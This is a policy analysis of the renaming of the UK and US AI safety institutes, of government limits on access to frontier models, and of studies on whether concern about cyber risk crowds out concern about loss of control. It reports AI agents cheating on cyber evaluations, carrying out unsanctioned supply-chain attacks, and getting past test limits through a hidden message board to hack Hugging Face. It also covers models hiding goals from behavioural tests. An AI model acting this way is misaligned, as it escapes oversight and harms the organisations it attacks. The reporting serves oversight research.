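In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, by the lawyer Mando Rachovitsa, describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology told scientists who worked with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. The administration preferred the term "demonstrable risks", which fits cyber attacks better than loss of control, because testers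 can demonstrate cyber attacks today and nobody has yet seen a loss of control.

Rachovitsa also reports that Britain and the United States proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes, and that the other members refused. The refusal had ended by December 2025, when Adam Beaumont, then running the British institute, called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). He presented the change as a commitment to rigorous evidence.

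In late 2024, CAISI and the British institute, then under their old names, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In 2026, they jointly tested the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading American models.

By November 2026 the American body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. *AP sources* (2026), the version carried by PBS News, said that the White House had asked officials at the centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. With so little published, outsiders cannot compare the centre's work on cyber attack with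 its work on loss of control. The centre's weakness affects both subjects, so it is poor evidence that one displaced the other.

### The critics and the replies

On the day Britain announced its decision, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, complained in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the new remit covered only harms with a clear perpetrator. It said that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that a malfunction in a power grid or on a battlefield could be devastating. It compared considering only misuse to ignoring an airliner's safety and worrying only about who the pilot was. The group described the press release accurately, but the research agenda published three months later included the deception and evasion that the group feared the institute would neglect.

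Rachovitsa argues more broadly that both institutes now deal only with security risks, and that the British one has removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public material. The claim about wording is better supported than the claim about work. Rachovitsa thinks the British agenda leaves little room for societal resilience and human influence, yet both are among its six areas, and in December 2025 the institute published a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants. The real loss is the work on bias. Kyle said that other parts of his department would deal with it, but they do not have the institute's early access to unreleased models.

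Other critics worry about the institute's partners. Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Khlaaf warned that officials might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" under "the banner of security" and so approve systems before they were ready. The models can have security flaws, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

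The government's announcement gave that last point some support. Alongside the institute's new remit, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services, although the institute tests Anthropic's models. The institute also has close ties to the security services. Beaumont had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, and in 2025 the institute ran exercises with national security partners to prepare for future AI capabilities. None of the 72 blog posts is mainly about military AI, but this is weak reassurance because the government would be most likely to keep military work secret.

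*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins its argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed ways to measure the risks of nuclear power. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk, and society, through its representatives and regulators, should decide how much to accept.

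Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over both jobs in AI. These groups cite a race with China and speculative existential risks to justify rapid military use of systems that would fail older standards. They also borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and give them weaker meanings. On this account, the security and catastrophic-risk framings reinforce each other and lower the standards for the AI that armed forces use.

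The argument fits security in the sense of strategic advantage, where the remedy is to build faster. It fits less well for people who fear extinction, because some of the most prominent want governments to halt development altogether. The British institute's Autonomous Systems team uses fault tree analysis, as nuclear and aviation engineers do, to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A fault tree shows how control could fail, but somebody still has to decide what chance of failure is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that no democratic body has decided this for AI.

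Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the institutes' remits narrowed while testing of models' behaviour grew, which they call a "verification retreat". Their evidence of narrowing is mostly changes of name, and the British research programme does not support this claim. Their point about testing is more serious, because a model that hides a goal during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had the goal. Good behaviour therefore cannot prove that a hidden goal is absent, and more money for behavioural tests would not solve the problem. They want testers to examine models' internal workings too. In studies they cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside testers usually lack the access they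 would need to repeat this. The British institute had begun research of this kind by July 2025, under the name "white box control".

On a more favourable interpretation, the renaming protected work on extreme risks from politicians who disliked the word "safety". Three days earlier in Paris, Vance had disparaged talk of safety. After the renaming, the institute published an agenda on catastrophic harm from autonomous systems, attracted partners to the Alignment Project and received more money. This is consistent with political protection but does not prove it, because nobody can know what would have happened under the old name. The American centre also adopted words that its government liked but ended up without a leader or publications, so a new name may help an institute that ministers already value but does not create that support.

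### Tests on simulated networks

In 2026 both concerns became more pressing. The British institute tests the hacking ability of AI agents on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the agents try to break into. An attack usually takes many steps, such as finding a weak machine, stealing a password and moving to a more important machine, and failing at any step can stop it.

According to NCSC figures in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of the steps in eighteen months, at about £65 an attempt. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better at such attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of its simulations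 from start to finish.

On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The designers had not planted a way in. But the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

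The cyber tests also produced evidence about loss of control. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Its investigation, published on 23 October, examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services that the target relies on. In separate simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

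The institute had built these tests to find out what a criminal could do with a model, but they also showed what a model might do on its own. Concern about cyber attack can therefore increase attention to loss of control in practice, whatever words people use. An agent with hacking skills and a goal may use those skills on targets that its operators never chose. The incident did not meet the strict definition of loss of control, but it was evidence of behaviour that could lead to it. The remedies again came from security engineering, and by 1 October the institute had tightened the protection around its tests.

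### Government control of access to models

American steps on access to frontier models that summer had a narrower justification. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the sequence. An executive order in early June created a voluntary arrangement for the government to see the most capable models before any other outside partner. The models covered are those above a classified threshold. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it suspended access for all customers. The government lifted the controls on 1 July.

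Lutnick's stated grounds were technologies essential to American national security, and the government's dispute with Anthropic was over a flaw that adversaries might use to bypass the model's safeguards. Both concern hostile people gaining a capability rather than a model acting against its operators. RUSI calls these steps securitisation, and they fit the threat version that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe, which involves adversaries, urgency and secret criteria.

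Restricting access to a model, like protecting its weights, can still help against loss of control, but how much it helps depends on models outside the government's reach. The British institute estimated in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Restricting a closed American model therefore delays others' access to its abilities by months.

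RUSI also raises a concern that critics of extinction talk did not consider: attention to who may use the most advanced models could draw attention away from basic cyber security, such as authentication, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. The Surrey researchers Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski similarly argued in August that spending on basics would protect Britain better than spending on training an advanced model, because documented AI-assisted attacks had relied on unpatched systems and default passwords. They added that AI did not yet find new ways into well-protected networks. December's test weakened that part of their argument, although the basics still stop the more common attacks. Neither RUSI nor the Surrey researchers show that any organisation neglected its patching because of frontier AI.

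In July several OpenAI agents got past the limits on a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to attack. The next American step came in early August, when the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials had not disclosed the document, the measures or the start date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

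The framework's publicly described purpose is to measure how well a model can hack. The Hugging Face incident raised the question of whether a model will hack without being told to, and outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished tests cover this. The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA addressed that question in their October guidance on "control incidents".

### Loss of control in British politics, autumn 2026

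In Britain, the Hugging Face incident prompted direct questions about control. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, whose Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had received Kyle's letter on the new name, wrote to Narayan, by then a minister attending cabinet. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the government had done to stop AI systems bypassing containment and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

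Narayan took up the theme in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) on 12 October. He wanted machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge", and said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". The institute would help to shape technical standards, and on the same day it published its view of which practices frontier companies most urgently needed. The budget announcement followed twelve days later. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the extra money to growing concern about cyber risks and to the security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Those incidents were both a cyber security problem and a control problem, and either description could support the spending.

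On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further than any of his ministers, telling a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). On the same day the AI Security Institute published a letter to him from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

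Burnham also told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Loss of control stayed on his agenda despite the attack, contrary to what a strict limit on worry or attention would predict. The AI Security Institute could advise him on both. The two dangers differ more in what the government has committed to do about them. Cyber defence has £130 million for its new shield and vulnerability centre, while Burnham's principle depends on an agreement he hopes to reach in the G20, the group of major economies, during Britain's presidency in 2027.

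## Experiments on whether one worry displaces another

Burnham was still talking about loss of control a week after a cyber attack, but nobody can know what he would have said without the attack. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads about a danger and comparing them with people who did not. Most of these experiments have tested the public, and the main one compared extinction with present harms such as bias, not with cyber attacks.

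Earlier evidence on the distraction argument was indirect. An early review of indicators in late 2023 concluded that talk of extinction had probably not, on balance, drawn attention away from present harms. Google searches for prominent critics of AI bias mostly held steady or rose after that spring's warnings, and foundations kept funding the critics' organisations. But the reviewer counted the Bletchley summit's focus on extreme risks as some evidence of crowding out, and estimated that interest in extinction had reduced searches about copyright. The reviewer thought each piece of evidence was weak on its own. Interest in all AI topics was also growing, which could have hidden a loss of attention to present harms.

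### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, each of whom took part only once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about harms that AI already causes, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep differences in style from affecting the answers, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like *The New York Times*.

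Participants then rated existential and present harms. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up a harm's probability with its severity, so in May they asked instead how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions, and each person rated every statement instead of one for each type of outcome.

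The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
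| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted the P values upwards, because three or four hypotheses would pass that threshold by luck even if none were true.

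Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by a small amount, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On the ten-point scale in June, the effect was not significant after adjustment. Concern about present harms did not fall correspondingly. Six of the seven comparisons for present harms were positive, but only one of those was significant.

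The exception is the May result for impact. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms, if they happened, 0.42 points lower, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps a biased hiring program looks less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. The drop did not recur in June, when there were more participants and each gave more ratings. The P value for the June estimate implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is compatible with a fall of 0.2 at most. The June result does not entirely rule out the May one, though, because half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American.

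In June, participants rated AI as less capable of causing existential harms than present harms, and existential harms as less likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising given that existential harms could include extinction. Some participants may not have taken the existential statements literally.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems. An online essay, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". The essayist takes extinction seriously and objected to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom", but argued that any bias it revealed ran against her own finding. That is a fair reason to trust the experiment,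 but not to apply its result to governments, and Hoes's "not automatically" fits the data better than the essay's flat denial.

### Why the result may not carry over to governments

The present harms in these experiments were bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Worry about cyber attacks could have a different effect, because cyber attacks overlap more with loss of control. The two worries could rise together, or people could treat defence against hackers as a substitute for work on control.

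The experiments also tested only whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms, as the critics feared. In government, an established subject is more likely to displace loss of control. Data from the participants who read only about present harms could show whether such reading lowers concern about extinction, but the article's text gives effect sizes only for the headlines about existential risk.

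Participants can also rate both dangers ten out of ten, but officials cannot spend the same money on both. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the first two experiments to rank the harms, which forces a choice, but they do not report in the article's main text how the headlines changed those rankings.

Participants saw five headlines in a single session, whereas ministers have heard about extinction and cyber attacks for years from advisers protecting their jobs and lobbyists selling products. Repeated warnings might lose their effect, or they might slowly make one danger the normal subject of AI policy. The experiment cannot show which happens.

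### Climate change during the pandemic

Researchers could test the finite pool of worry hypothesis on a much larger scale during Covid-19, because almost everyone had a new danger to worry about at the same time. If worry is limited, people should have become less worried about climate change.

Sisco and colleagues tracked self-reported worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China, along with Twitter and news coverage. As attention to Covid and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An earlier presentation of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People whose worry about Covid increased tended to worry more about climate change too, which the researchers summed up as "worry begets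 worry".

More coverage of Covid was associated with less coverage of climate change and terrorism, but more coverage of the economy and unemployment, both of which the pandemic was clearly making worse. This matches Zhu's finding that news about one issue can raise concern about another when reporters connect the two. Officials could similarly connect cyber security with loss of control.

British survey data also suggest that concern about one risk can hold up when attention shifts to another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of their four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became slightly more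 convinced that climate change was real. After three months of lockdown, 55% called it a bigger threat to the world than Covid, while 33% said the opposite.

Over the same period the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%, while 1.5% mentioned "covid". *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that people in the United States shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, when the country had record wildfires and droughts, and then dropped again.

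Evensen and colleagues could not rule out that climate protests and Australian wildfires between their surveys had raised concern about climate change just enough to offset any effect of the pandemic. They also suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of people's worries after decades of debate. Loss of control of AI is a much newer public concern and may be easier to dislodge. The survey questions measured beliefs about seriousness more than fear, so they may have missed some change in worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, describes the wider evidence as mixed and cites research showing that worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

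These were natural experiments, in which nobody chose who would face the pandemic. In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 3,203 American adults in April 2020 to a short survey about either Covid or climate change. For 800 of them, the last question listed six research programmes that taxes could fund, three on pandemic disease and three on climate change, and they ticked the ones they supported.

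| Average number of programmes supported, out of three | After questions on Covid | After questions on climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic research | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Climate research | 0.61 | 1.00 |

After answering questions on Covid, 64% of people supported none of the climate programmes, compared with 41% of those who had answered questions on climate change. Bostrom and colleagues took this as support for a limited "worry budget". But the study had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the Covid questions lowered support for climate research, which would be crowding out, or the climate questions raised it above its usual level.

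Bostrom and colleagues also found that people who supported more pandemic research tended to support more climate research, with a correlation of 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. They had predicted this "crowding-in" among people who want strong government action on shared threats generally. Both patterns can hold at once. For example, a minister who cares about AI risk may support work on both cyber attacks and loss of control, but favour whichever one the latest briefing covered.

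The finding on attention matters more for government documents than the one on worry, because a communiqué records what officials chose to discuss, and they may stop discussing a danger that still worries them. However, the size of the fall in attention to climate change during Covid is a poor guide to what a security framing of AI would do, because Covid affected daily life everywhere and filled the news for months, which no cyber attack has done.

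### Which messages move people

Campaigners have instead asked what would persuade the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each. On average, they saw each message a little more than three times. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero. Because respondents have to choose, they can't call everything important, as they can on a rating scale.

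Jobs ranked first, followed by children, whose three messages did well most consistently. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to a security framing, ranked third and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. One badly received message about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health.

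These scores measure preference, so they cannot show that one worry displaces another. Like shares of a text, they can rise for one message only if they fall for others, so a message can move people a good deal and still lose to a better one. Nobody measured whether reading about jobs made respondents less worried about extinction. The test also had no message about ordinary cyber attacks.

Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand regulation, and say they were among those whom warnings of extinction had "moved to action". The result was therefore unwelcome to them in one respect, but they were looking for a message that works and have an interest in concluding that they found one.

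Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, poor intuition for exponential growth and lack of comparable personal experience. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

Their strategy relies on one worry reinforcing another. For example, anger about chatbots that harm children might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophe. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, with news coverage of a teenager's suicide. But they acknowledge that such pressure could end with age limits on chatbots and do nothing about the larger danger.

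A later test included an argument that combined the dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. The argument, which was for safety guardrails, began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. The researchers found it compelling to men and women of both political leanings.

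The Hugging Face episode links the two framings because it was a cyber attack that no person had ordered. A successful message included it, which fits the idea of frame bridging. This may help explain why a message that ended in catastrophe worked, even though existential risk had come last in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues the year before. Engagious did not compare randomly chosen groups, so it could not separate the effect of the hacking story from that of the earlier points about jobs and children.

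### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have compared the effects of a cyber security framing of AI and a loss-of-control framing on the public or policymakers. Two earlier studies come closest.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of GovAI's 2019 report on a 2018 survey of Americans, describes an experiment that gave people different short news articles about an AI arms race. One quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another warned that the race could increase the risk of catastrophe. The experiment compared security, in the sense of strategic advantage, with fear of disaster. But the danger came from rivalry between states, and neither article was about defending computers or AI escaping human control.

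The other study, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, tested politicians' offices. Researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some only described the think tank. The researchers recorded whether the offices clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar. According to the Living Library, the stories covered subjects such as growing competition with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match. Offices that received a story engaged 30% more than those that received only the description, and expert information had about the same effect. A click shows that an office was interested in a subject, but not which other subjects it neglected as a result.

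A direct test would need at least four groups, who would read about cyber attacks, loss of control, both, or something unrelated such as gardening. Everyone would then divide an imaginary £100 million between cyber defence, research on keeping AI under control, and hospitals. Suppose the gardening group gave £25 million to control research. If the group that read only about cyber attacks gave it £15 million, that would be crowding out, whereas £30 million, with the extra taken from hospitals, would be reinforcement. Neither Hoes and Gilardi's ratings nor Bostrom and colleagues' two-group design could distinguish these outcomes as clearly.

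Researchers could run a version of this with legislators by email, sending some offices a story about thieves who stole a model and others a story about a model that broke out of its test environment. They would then offer every office briefings on both subjects, to see whether interest in one reduced requests for the other.
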